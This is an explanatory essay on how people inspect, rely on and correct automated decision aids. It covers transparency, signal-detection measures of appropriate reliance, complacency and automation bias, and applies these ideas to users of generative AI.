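# Inspecting and correcting automated decisions: what research on automation transparency shows, and what it means for users of generative AI

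## What a person must do to catch and correct an automated decision

Human factors researchers study how people work with machines. They have long studied cases where a machine makes part of a decision and a person is responsible for the result. Autopilots, medical alarms and route planners work this way, and so do language models, the programs behind chatbots. These systems are often right, and the person is there partly to catch their mistakes. Designers try to help by showing more of how the system reached its answer. Much of the research is about whether this makes people better at rejecting wrong answers or mostly more willing to accept right ones.

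For example, a planner might have to send one of two uncrewed vehicles to search a stretch of coast. A decision aid compares the vehicles and recommends one as Plan A, with the other as Plan B. The map shows rain on Plan A's route, but the aid's calculation doesn't include it.

The case comes from a laboratory experiment reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), in which 131 undergraduates each worked through 200 such missions, with at most 25 seconds for each. The vehicles differed in travel time, fuel consumption and how easily outsiders could discover them. Lower was better on all three, and each mission specified how much each one counted. The aid, called the Recommender, gave wrong advice on a quarter of the missions because it had missed a relevant factor, miscalculated the effect of one, or both. On the fuller of two displays, bar charts showed the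 scores the Recommender had calculated, with a symbol above the bar for each factor it had taken into account, so the rain symbol was absent if it had missed the rain.

Some invented numbers make the planner's job easier to follow. Suppose travel time counts for 80 per cent and the vehicles tie on everything else. Plan A needs 20 minutes by the Recommender's reckoning and Plan B needs 24, but the rain adds 8 minutes to Plan A. To get from the recommendation to the right vehicle, the planner has to do five things:

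1. *Decide to check.* The Recommender is right on three missions out of four, time is short, and agreeing takes no work.
2. *Notice that something is wrong.* The clue is an absence, since the rain symbol appears on the map but not above the bar.
3. *Find the cause.* Here the rain is missing altogether. On another mission the symbol might be present with the wrong number beside it.
4. *Decide whether to override*, which means to replace or stop the automated output. With the rain counted, Plan A takes 28 minutes against 24, so it should go.
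5. *Repair the result.* In the laboratory this means choosing Plan B. A working planner may have no ready alternative and may have to draw a new route or wait for the weather.

If the rain adds 2 minutes instead of 8, Plan A takes 22 minutes and is still the better choice. A planner could check the advice, spot the missing symbol and trace the mistake, yet end up with the worse vehicle by rejecting Plan A. The experimenters deliberately included cases like this so that participants could not simply pick Plan B at the first sign of a fault. In 10 per cent of the missions where the advice was right, the Recommender had made an error that did not change the outcome.

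People also fail earlier in the sequence. The missing symbol was in plain view on the fuller display, yet participants rejected wrong plans no more often than with the plainer one. The experimenters recorded choices, decision times and ratings, but not where people looked, so the data would look much the same for a participant who never checked and one who checked and misjudged.

Choosing to see more information, even for a sensible reason, does not guarantee a more accurate decision either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), people doing a version of the same task could choose on each mission whether to see the fuller display. They asked for it on 41 per cent of missions, and more often on those they found difficult, which seems sensible, but their decisions were no more accurate. The fuller display did not improve accuracy in these experiments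 even when everyone had to see it, so the result does not show that people chose the wrong missions.

Some people skip the middle of the sequence. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice in flight, who used a decision aid that displayed its confidence in its advice. A common strategy was to disagree whenever confidence was low, without trying to find out what was wrong. This made some sense, since the low-confidence advice was right only a quarter of the time, but it meant rejecting the good advice along with the bad.

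### The person as supervisor

The planner's role is called supervisory control, a term engineers developed for undersea machines. The person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when necessary, rather than doing each step by hand. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) gave particular attention to supervisory control in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms.

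Suppose an operator is using a remotely controlled arm on the seabed to take a nut off a bolt. Under direct control, the operator steers every grip and turn. Under supervisory control, the operator stores a routine (grip the nut, give it half a turn, pull, and repeat if it resists), starts it and watches. The operator's main work is now judging whether the arm is doing the right thing, instead of moving it. Stepping in is a separate skill, because the operator has to take over a half-finished task, and the hand controls may not match the arm's position.

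What supervision involves depends on how much of the job the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what automation can do into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The Recommender takes in the factors on the map, computes scores and picks a vehicle, but the planner makes the final choice.

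The stages help a person find the cause of an error, because an error can enter at one stage and show up at another. The Recommender leaves out the rain while gathering or analysing information, and the planner sees the result as a bad choice. The planner can trace the error back to its cause only because the map shows the weather independently of the Recommender. If the map's weather data also came from the Recommender, the bars and the map would agree and both would be wrong.

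Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model as a guide to what designers should automate and how far. It evaluates a design primarily by its effect on human performance. Secondary criteria include the system's reliability and the consequences of bad decisions. They reasoned that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it, and can impose new coordination demands on the operator. Checking the Recommender's sums is one of those new demands.

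In an exchange with another researcher, David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models like the four-stage one may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail to match real-life observations. It is therefore safer to use the four stages to identify where an error can enter than to predict what a person will do about it. The same is largely true of the five steps, because a real planner returns to earlier steps, or overrides the decision first and looks for the cause afterwards.

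### What a system shows and what a user can find out

Automation transparency is what a system shows about its goals, its reasons and the results it expects. Researchers grade it in levels, and the two displays in the vehicle task are at different levels. The US National Academies' definition, which Tatasciore and colleagues quote, instead refers to providing "a real-time understanding of the actions of the AI system". Under that definition, a display that nobody understood would not count as transparent. Defining transparency by what the system shows leaves open whether anyone understands it, so the experiments have to test that.

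The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design requirements from the US aviation regulator, calls for an automated system to keep its user informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output, and to report its own failure or degradation. This is a sound minimum, but the Recommender could meet it and still mislead the planner, because it has not broken down when it misses the rain and so has no failure to report.

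Inspectability is how far a user can find out, by looking or asking, what an output is based on. It overlaps with transparency, and some researchers use the two words almost interchangeably, but they can differ. When participants in the 2025 experiments left the fuller display closed, they could not see the Recommender's reasons but could still open the display to find them. The fuller display shows that the rain is missing but offers no way to ask why, so a user could not tell whether the cause was a faulty sensor or a badly written rule.

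In an early experiment on inspectability, *Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders*, Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues (2012) tested a program that suggested bands to Facebook users based on what their friends liked. The program weighted each friend by how much their likes overlapped with the user's, then scored each band by adding up the weights of the friends who liked it. The experiment tested inspection by showing some of the 267 participants only a list of ten suggestions, and others a graph they could click on to trace any suggestion back to particular friends and likes. It tested control by letting some participants adjust the weights of the bands they liked, others the weights of their friends, and others neither.

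Participants reported that inspection and control each made the system easier to understand. Those who understood it better also tended to feel more in control, and those who felt more in control tended to rate the recommendations higher and be more satisfied with the system. The study is useful for the planner's problem because it separates finding out what an output is based on from being able to change it, which a good interface tends to combine.

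The study by Knijnenburg and colleagues is weak evidence about catching errors, though. It measured opinions, and a band someone dislikes is not an error in the way that a route through unnoticed rain is. To separate the effects of adjusting and inspecting, the researchers also had participants adjust the weights before inspecting the results, so nobody could find a fault in the graph and then go back to fix it. Participants clearly liked being able to inspect the results, but this design could not show whether inspecting them would have led to better corrections.

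### Relying too much and too little

Reliance means acting on a system's output, whereas trust is an attitude. A planner with ten seconds left may rely on a Recommender she does not trust. Good reliance is selective, which requires some idea of when the system is likely to fail. That idea is part of a person's mental model, their working beliefs about how the system behaves and where it goes wrong.

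The standard terms for bad reliance on automation, misuse and disuse, come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. In 1995, for example, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for about a day after its navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship ran aground. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, and Parasuraman and Riley attributed much of it to false alarms. An operator who has silenced forty false alarms has good reason to ignore the next one, but doing so will occasionally have very bad results.

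Later experimenters narrowed "misuse" and "disuse" to single decisions. In the vehicle task, accepting a wrong Plan A is misuse and rejecting a right one is disuse. This lets researchers count instances of each, but a planner who commits one act of misuse in a hundred missions may still have sensible habits.

Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the consequences for human performance. The operator's role then becomes a by-product of the automation, made up of whatever the machine could not do. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, which is a reason not to blame every missed error on the person who missed it. For example, giving someone 25 seconds and no independent source of weather data is bad job design.

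### How generative models change the job

A generative model produces new text, images or code in response to a request. Using one is still a form of supervisory control, because the user sets a goal, monitors the output and intervenes. But a chatbot session is less well defined than the vehicle task, which makes each of the five steps harder.

If the planner asks a language model to plan the whole coastal search, it might return two pages with a timetable, fuel stops and a crew list. This open-ended output comes with no Plan B for comparison and no fixed list of factors to consider, so nothing shows the planner that rain was left out. It also makes little sense to accept or reject the output as a whole, because the timetable may be wrong and the crew list excellent. The planner can misuse one paragraph and disuse the next. Asking for a new version to fix the errors is easy, but the new version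 may change parts that were right.

A language model also has no fixed task. The Recommender does one thing, so its record on past missions is a fair guide to the next. A user may ask the same language model to summarise a contract and then to write a spreadsheet formula, and knowing how far to rely on it for contracts doesn't tell them much about its reliability on spreadsheets.

In the vehicle experiment, the bar chart reflected the calculation behind the recommendation, including its errors. The rain symbol was missing because the calculation had left out the rain. A language model asked for its reasons generates more text, which is usually fluent and plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. Researchers call an explanation faithful when the stated reasons are the ones that determined the answer. The intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer may also be unfaithful.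 A planner who reads "I have allowed for the weather" still has to check whether the timetable accounts for rain.

Finally, users of generative AI are often not trained operators. Participants in the vehicle experiment took a 20-minute tutorial, completed 20 missions by hand before they saw any advice, and knew from their training that the Recommender was "only reasonably reliable". After each mission they learned whether the Recommender had been right. Most people who put a question to a chatbot have had no such preparation, and nobody tells them afterwards which answers were wrong. Many of them ask because they could not do the task themselves.

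## Measuring whether people reject the wrong outputs

A planner who accepts every suggestion from the Recommender will be right on three missions out of four without looking at the map. To distinguish her from a planner who checks the suggestions, experimenters score decisions about correct and wrong advice separately.

The *hit rate* is the share of correct recommendations that the person accepts, and the *correct rejection rate* is the share of wrong ones that the person rejects. Accepting a wrong recommendation is called a *false alarm*, so the false alarm rate is one minus the correct rejection rate. The term is confusing for people who work with actual alarms.

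Neither rate means much alone, since anyone can reach a correct rejection rate of 100 per cent by rejecting everything. Signal detection theory combines them into two numbers, which separate how well someone tells correct advice from wrong advice from how readily they agree:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. It gives 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent. Sensitivity, d′, is zero for someone who accepts wrong advice as often as correct advice, and it grows as the two rates move apart. Response bias, c, is negative for someone who leans towards agreeing.

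### A worked example

In an invented example, a system makes 100 recommendations, each a choice between two plans, and 75 are correct. Without extra information, a planner accepts 80 per cent of the correct recommendations and rejects 60 per cent of the wrong ones. Her false alarm rate is 40 per cent, so d′ = 0.842 − (−0.253), or about 1.10, and c = −½ (0.842 − 0.253), or about −0.29. With a fuller display, she accepts 88 per cent of the correct recommendations and still rejects 60 per cent of the wrong ones.

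| | Correct advice accepted (of 75) | Wrong advice accepted (of 25) | Right decisions (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 75 | 25 | 75 | – | – |
| Plain display | 60 | 10 | 75 | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Fuller display | 66 | 10 | 81 | 1.43 | −0.46 |
| Plain display, warier planner | 52 | 7 | 70 | 1.09 | +0.04 |

With the fuller display, the planner still accepts 10 of the 25 wrong recommendations. Her accuracy rises by six points and her sensitivity (d′) by almost a third only because she accepts correct advice that she used to reject. The vehicle-planning experiments produced this pattern, so a higher d′ does not by itself show that people catch more errors.

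With the plain display, the planner and the system together do no better than the system alone, because she catches 15 errors but also rejects 15 good plans.

The last row shows the opposite problem. This planner catches three more errors than the one above who used the same plain display, but she is no better at telling correct advice from wrong. She rejects more plans overall, including eight more good ones. Being stricter in this way is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong plan does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. This is true in some jobs, such as those where a needless rejection wastes five minutes and a missed error sinks a ship.

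The formulas also need a correction when either rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes the usual one, which replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of recommendations of that kind. With 75 correct and 25 wrong recommendations, this correction gives the planner who accepts everything a d′ of about 0.42, although she has not distinguished correct recommendations from wrong ones. This is a good reason to publish the two raw rates alongside d′ and c.

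### Agreement, accuracy and trust

Many studies use simpler measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Sixteen measured the accuracy of final decisions, eight measured how often people agreed with the AI, and eight measured how often they switched their answer after seeing its advice. The review included only experiments that also measured appropriate reliance in some way, so it left out several that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

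Agreement is the easiest of these measures to misread, because it rises whether the extra advice people accept is right or wrong. In the invented example, it rises from 70 to 76 recommendations with the fuller display. If all six extra recommendations accepted had been wrong, agreement would still have risen to 76, but right decisions would have fallen from 75 to 69.

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) asked 72 students to steer a simulated ship away from collisions with the help of an aid called Caskade. Of the aid's 32 recommendations to turn, 28 were correct. Students followed 72 per cent of the correct recommendations and 68 per cent of the wrong ones, so they were barely selective. The first figure alone could be mistaken for healthy caution, because it is somewhat below the aid's reliability.

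Overall accuracy measures how often people's final decisions are correct, but it is almost useless for measuring whether they reject wrong outputs when errors are rare. Suppose a system is right 98 times in 100. Someone who accepts every recommendation without checking scores 98, while someone who catches both errors but wrongly rejects three good recommendations scores 97.

Scores that combine responses to correct and wrong advice can mislead in the same way. In an experiment with an AI that drew on several kinds of input, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode 40.0 per cent of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against reading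 the improvement as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong. If most advice is correct, this kind of score can rise just because people agree slightly more often with all advice.

Stated trust is an even less direct measure of whether people reject wrong outputs. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, gathered studies that had both asked people how much they trusted an automated system and recorded whether they used it or followed its advice. The average correlation between trust and behaviour across people, weighted by study size, was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, though the 0.71 came from a study of six people.

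*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the published meta-analysis that grew out of this work, also found a low correlation between the two. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, better reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A designer who judged an improvement by trust ratings would therefore expect a much larger change in behaviour than occurred.

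Other experiments have found closer links. Pharmer and colleagues report a correlation of 0.45 between trust and following Caskade's advice, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports 0.425 between people's stated reliance on an AI system and their tendency to follow it. Even these correlations leave roughly 80 per cent of the variation unexplained. A low correlation across people also doesn't show that trust has no effect, because people may rate the same level of trust differently, and each person's trust may still influence what they do.

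Even if trust correlated perfectly with agreement, it would predict only how often people agree with a system, not whether the outputs they agree with are correct.

Trust may be somewhat more useful for predicting whether people check. Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, inferred from eye movements, so people who trusted a system more tended to look at it less. The average comes from only three correlations in two studies, with 35 and 6 participants, so it is very weak evidence.

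### Preference and proxy tasks

Researchers also ask people which explanation they prefer, or test whether people can predict what a system will do. The prediction test is a *proxy task*, a stand-in for making actual decisions with the system's help. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared both measures with how well people made those decisions.

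Their participants looked at photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients in each meal, and it was right three times in four. It explained its answers by showing either four photographs of meals it had identified as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer, while in the real task 102 different people gave their own answers, and most of them could see the AI's recommendation.

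People who did the proxy task tended to prefer and trust the AI that showed examples. Among people who did the real task, 63 per cent preferred the ingredient lists and 65 per cent trusted them more. Yet they were worse at catching the AI's errors with the lists. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48 per cent of the time with ingredient lists, compared with 63 per cent with examples.

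Overall accuracy would have hidden this too. When the AI was right, participants scored 78 per cent with examples and 81 per cent with ingredient lists. Combining these scores with those from when the AI was wrong, weighted by how often each case occurred, gives about 74 and 73 per cent, so the two conditions would have looked nearly equal. Both figures are slightly below the AI's own accuracy of 75 per cent.

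Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the reversal. People have to read an explanation to predict the AI's answer from it, but when judging a plate of food they can skip the explanation and take the AI's recommendation. This is plausible, but the experiments did not measure how closely people read. The main results did hold when the researchers repeated both experiments.

### Whether the advice changed the decision

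A planner may accept a correct recommendation because it persuaded her, or because she would have picked the same vehicle anyway. The hit rate treats these alike. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a way to separate them. The person first answers alone, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer, and the researcher calculates two rates:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the advice.
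- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person stuck to the first answer.

Suppose a planner's first answer is wrong on 20 missions where the system's advice is right, and she switches to the advice on 14 of them. Her first answer is right on another 10 missions where the advice is wrong, and she keeps it on 6. Her relative AI reliance is 70 per cent and her relative self-reliance is 60 per cent. Missions where she and the system agreed from the start don't count towards either measure.

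Having two rates matters because a change to a display can move them in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance, compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case. Explanations with examples also lowered relative self-reliance, by between 1.0 and 24.6 per cent compared with no explanation. The interval is wide, so the size of the harm is very uncertain, but a single combined score could have shown no change. The result is also hard to reconcile with the meals experiment, where examples helped people resist wrong advice. The tasks and measures differed, so it would be rash to conclude that examples are good or bad for error-catching in general.

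This approach leaves out some cases in which inspection works. The planner might first pick the wrong vehicle, see that the Recommender picked it too, then study the display, notice the missing rain and change her mind. The plain correct rejection rate counts this mission, but both of this approach's rates exclude it because her first answer and the advice were wrong.

Asking people for a first answer may also change how they behave. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people performed best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the system's recommendation. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used a similar procedure for at least part of the work. People who normally see the advice first may check it less carefully than participants in those studies.

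### Detecting, locating and correcting an error

A rejection does not show what the person noticed. She may have *detected* that something was wrong, *located* the missing rain, or disliked the look of Plan A. When there are only two plans, rejecting the wrong one also *corrects* the decision, and someone choosing at random would do that half the time.

An experimenter can separate these outcomes by asking participants whether the advice contains an error, having them point to it, and scoring their correction. These steps matter most when the error doesn't change the answer, as with the harmless errors in the vehicle task. Accepting the plan is correct in those cases whether or not the participant noticed the error, so the choice alone doesn't show whether they did.

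Asking people questions can also skew the results, because it prompts them to look more closely. Buçinca and colleagues had 11 more people do the meals task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples. Most people had also preferred them in the proxy task, but not in the real one. The researchers concluded that thinking aloud had probably made participants engage more with the explanations than they otherwise would.

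Researchers need to score correction separately from rejection whenever there is more than one way to replace a bad output. In the second ship experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, participants who overrode the aid still had to choose how sharply to turn. When the aid's advice was wrong, ships passed about 21 pixels apart if participants rejected it and 56 to 58 pixels apart if they followed it. A larger gap is safer, so the ships passed less safely when participants correctly rejected the advice.

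This may be partly because the researchers defined the best turn partly by efficiency and the rules of navigation, so the best turn overall might not leave the widest gap. Either way, counting rejections would have recorded those near misses as successes.

### Planted errors and artificial error rates

To calculate any of these rates, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong, so they usually plant the errors. In seven of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, researchers simulated the AI entirely.

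Planting errors lets researchers control what there is to find, but the planted errors may not resemble those of a real system. In the meals experiments, the simulated AI mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon, which anyone could see by glancing at the ingredient list. A real system may make errors that leave no such trace, and a high detection rate for planted errors is little evidence that people would catch them.

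It also matters which problems the aid gets wrong. If errors fall at random, participants can't use a problem's difficulty to judge whether the advice is likely to be wrong, as they often could at work. Pharmer and colleagues tried to restore this cue in their second experiment by making the aid wrong on 41 per cent of difficult problems, 27 per cent of moderate ones and none of the easy ones. Participants followed its advice less as the problems got harder, from 81 per cent on easy ones to 64 per cent on difficult ones. This design is more realistic, but its results are harder to interpret, because someone who distrusts all advice on hard problems will reject more of the wrong advice without detecting any errors.

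Researchers also set error rates far higher than buyers would accept in a real system, because rare errors produce very little data. The vehicle task's designers set the Recommender's reliability at 75 per cent partly for this reason. The first ship experiment used a reliability of 87.5 per cent, which the researchers describe as "chosen somewhat arbitrarily". Each participant saw only four turn recommendations that were wrong, so a single decision changed that person's correct rejection rate by 25 percentage points.

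Some designs make as many as half the items wrong, which yields plenty of data but makes human review look more useful than it would be if errors were rare. The invented planner with the fuller display, for example, accepts 88 per cent of correct advice and rejects 60 per cent of wrong advice. If half the recommendations are wrong, she makes the right decision 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the system alone. If only 2 in 100 are wrong, the same rates of acceptance and rejection make her right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the system alone, so her review lowers accuracy.

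Her habits would probably change, too. People who see an error in every other item learn to expect errors, especially if they get feedback after each decision. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes earlier work in which people rejected less of the wrong advice when the automation was more reliable. A correct rejection rate measured with frequent errors is therefore probably higher than the rate for a system that seldom fails.

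Finally, some participants have no way to check the answer. In the meals experiment, people who received no advice were right only 46 per cent of the time on what was effectively a yes-or-no question. Participants could notice that the AI had mistaken a beet for bacon, but if it had recognised every ingredient and misjudged the fat, most of them could not have detected the error. The rate of correct rejections would then measure luck and general suspicion. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, and many set tasks unrelated to what the participants knew. When such a study finds that an explanation did not help people reject wrong advice, the explanation may have been poor, or the participants may have lacked the knowledge to use a good one.

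## Deciding when to check

The planner can find the missing rain only if she looks for it, and looking takes time she could spend on the next mission. If the Recommender were wrong once in a thousand missions instead of once in four, she would probably stop looking. Whether that would be a mistake depends on how much harm an error would do and how good she is at finding one.

### What a check costs and what it saves

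A check pays when

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, r is the chance that the check reveals the error, L is the loss the person avoids by catching it, and C is the cost of the check. To see why, compare two policies. Someone who never checks loses pL per output on average. Someone who always checks pays C every time and still loses p(1 − r)L through errors that the check doesn't reveal. Always checking is cheaper when C + p(1 − r)L is less than pL, and rearranging this gives the rule.

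Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Recommender is wrong on 1 mission in 100, and that a 30-second check catches 4 in 5 of its errors. In one job an error wastes 10 minutes, and in another it means repeating a 10-hour search.

| | Chance of error | Chance the check reveals it | Loss avoided | Average saving per check | Cost of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap error | 1% | 80% | 10 min | 0.08 min | 0.5 min |
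| Costly error | 1% | 80% | 600 min | 4.8 min | 0.5 min |
| Costly error, poor check | 1% | 5% | 600 min | 0.3 min | 0.5 min |

The planner should skip the check in the first job and make it in the second, although the Recommender is equally reliable in both. Checking is worthwhile once the error rate reaches about 6 per cent in the first job and about 0.1 per cent in the second.

In the last row the error is just as serious, but the display hardly ever reveals it, perhaps because the display and the Recommender use the same faulty weather data. Looking at the display is then a waste of time, however much is at stake. A four-minute call to a weather station would be worth making if it revealed four errors in five.

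The rule leaves out the harm a check can do. If checking leads the planner to reject 2 per cent of correct recommendations, and each needless rejection wastes 10 minutes, this adds about 0.2 minutes to each check on average. That hardly matters when the alternative is repeating a ten-hour search, but it could change the decision in a closer case.

A bigger problem is that nobody tells the planner the error rate, and a run of good advice is weaker evidence than it seems. If something hasn't happened in n tries, the usual rule of thumb is that its true rate could still be as high as 3/n. After 100 correct recommendations in a row, the Recommender might still be wrong 3 per cent of the time. About 50 in a row would justify skipping the check in the cheap job, but the costly one would need nearly 3,000. The planner could know that all of those were correct only if somebody had checked them. A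 display of the system's confidence could help her estimate the risk on each mission, provided the confidence is accurate.

Checking takes effort as well as time. Grier and colleagues (2003) describe studies in which people on long watches for rare faults reported worse moods, restlessness, fatigue and headaches. These findings fit the view that people miss signals because prolonged attention wears them out. If so, a check on every mission may make the later checks worse.

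### Complacency or sensible neglect

Researchers call it *complacency* when people monitor automation too little because it usually works. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people did several flight tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Participants whose system had constant reliability missed more of its failures than those whose system alternated between high and low reliability. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the later research and concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. They linked it to *automation bias*, which is following automated advice instead of checking the available evidence.

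Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected to the word "complacency". They wrote that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about safety investigations). They argue that someone with several instruments to watch should look at each one only as often as the likely faults justify. Even a person who does this perfectly will miss some faults that come and go between looks, so a missed fault doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher would have to show that the person looked less often than the best strategy required.

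The planner who skips checks in the low-stakes job will accept every wrong recommendation, but she is still managing her time well. Accepting wrong recommendations is therefore not enough to show that someone checks too little. Still, it doesn't follow that people who skip checks have usually worked out whether checking is worth the time, or that they would get the answer right if they tried.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* directly compares how people divide their attention in a simulated flight with one automated task against the strategy that has the lowest penalty under the model. Applied to earlier data, the model gave a higher penalty to the monitoring of people with constant, highly reliable automation. This is evidence against the view that it was sensible for them to neglect the automation, though the result depends on the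 penalties the modellers chose.

The optimal strategy in this model is the same however reliable the automation is. This can still be consistent with the rule above. If errors are harmful enough, a system that fails one time in ten and one that fails one time in three are both worth checking every time.

The choice of word also affects what people do about the problem. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that "over-reliance" suggests a misleading explanation of why people miss things when they use computer support. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address every cause. If a planner misses the rain because the symbol is tiny, training her to trust the Recommender less won't help much.

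### An experiment where checking was easy

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested automation bias in a task where the evidence was always on the screen. According to Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges, and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events.

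Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It was right on 88 events, stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, or about 41 per cent, while students without an aid missed an average of 0.18. (The report's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65 per cent, but an average of 2.44 misses implies 59.) Researchers call these misses *omission errors*. *Commission errors*, in which people follow a wrong instruction, were even more common. On average, students followed the aid on 3.92 of the six occasions when it was wrong, and nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times.

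Even so, the aided students did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for the unaided students. They gained about 11 correct responses on the events where the aid was right and lost about 6 where it failed. If all mistakes were equally serious, the aid was worth having. It would have done more harm than good only if mistakes on the events where it failed were more than about 1.8 times as serious as the others.

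Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) took the experiment as a warning about modern cockpits, but a study of students pressing buttons can't support that conclusion. The results do bear on whether skipping checks is sensible. The students underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94. Someone who expects nearly one instruction in five to be wrong has a good reason to glance at an accurate gauge on the same screen.

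The aided students did not obviously put the attention they saved to better use either. Their joystick tracking was not significantly better than that of the unaided students, and they found the work just as hard. However, the joystick needed constant attention and mistakes had no bad consequences for the students, so even a glance may not have seemed worth the effort.

Students who followed more of the wrong instructions also tended to agree more strongly that the aid let them offload responsibility. The correlation was 0.66, which is high for a study of this kind. But the students answered after the flights, so some may have formed this view afterwards to explain what they had done.

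A follow-up with 144 students tested several remedies. Some students worked in pairs, some were told in training that they must verify every instruction, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. None of these measures significantly reduced either kind of error. Telling students about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, reduced commission errors from an average of 3.84 out of six with the usual training to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors.

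The two errors plausibly responded differently because a wrong instruction gives the person something to check, whereas nothing prompts them to check for an event the aid never announces. The failure of the "Verify" label is a reason to doubt that approval prompts for AI agents will make users check, since users may click through them without looking.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The checking rule treats a person's skill at finding errors as fixed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation wears that skill away. Her short paper was mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. The argument goes roughly like this:

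1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest. The leftovers usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires more skill than normal running, because something has probably gone wrong and the operator may need to do something unusual.
3. Skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level, but after months of only watching, he may overcorrect and set it swinging around the target. He then has trouble telling whether the fault or his own steering is causing the swings. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often.
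4. Knowing what the process is doing right now takes time. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must step in suddenly has to act on very little information.
5. People can't watch for rare faults for long. Bainbridge put the limit at about half an hour, citing experiments on vigilance. An alarm can watch for them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks.
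6. The plant's owners installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator. If it also weighs more factors at greater speed, the operator can't check each decision as it happens, and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded that automation leaves people with a task that only someone already controlling the process could do. She added that the most successful systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

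The claims about fading skill and awareness are persuasive, but they mostly concern taking over a running process. The claim that a person can't check the computer is true of some systems, such as a controller that adjusts hundreds of valves a minute, but not of the one in the students' flight task, which they could check with one look at a gauge. Bainbridge's paper is also an argument supported by a few earlier studies and examples, not a test of the whole chain of claims.

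Still, her argument shows a weakness in deciding about each check separately. Every time the planner sensibly skips a check, she loses a little practice. A year later she may take longer to check a recommendation and find fewer errors when she does, so by the rule she should check even less. Skipping checks can eventually leave her unable to do her job, even if each decision to skip was reasonable.

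Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Plants commonly required operators to keep a log of readings, but she was less hopeful that this would make them pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### More automation and harder failures

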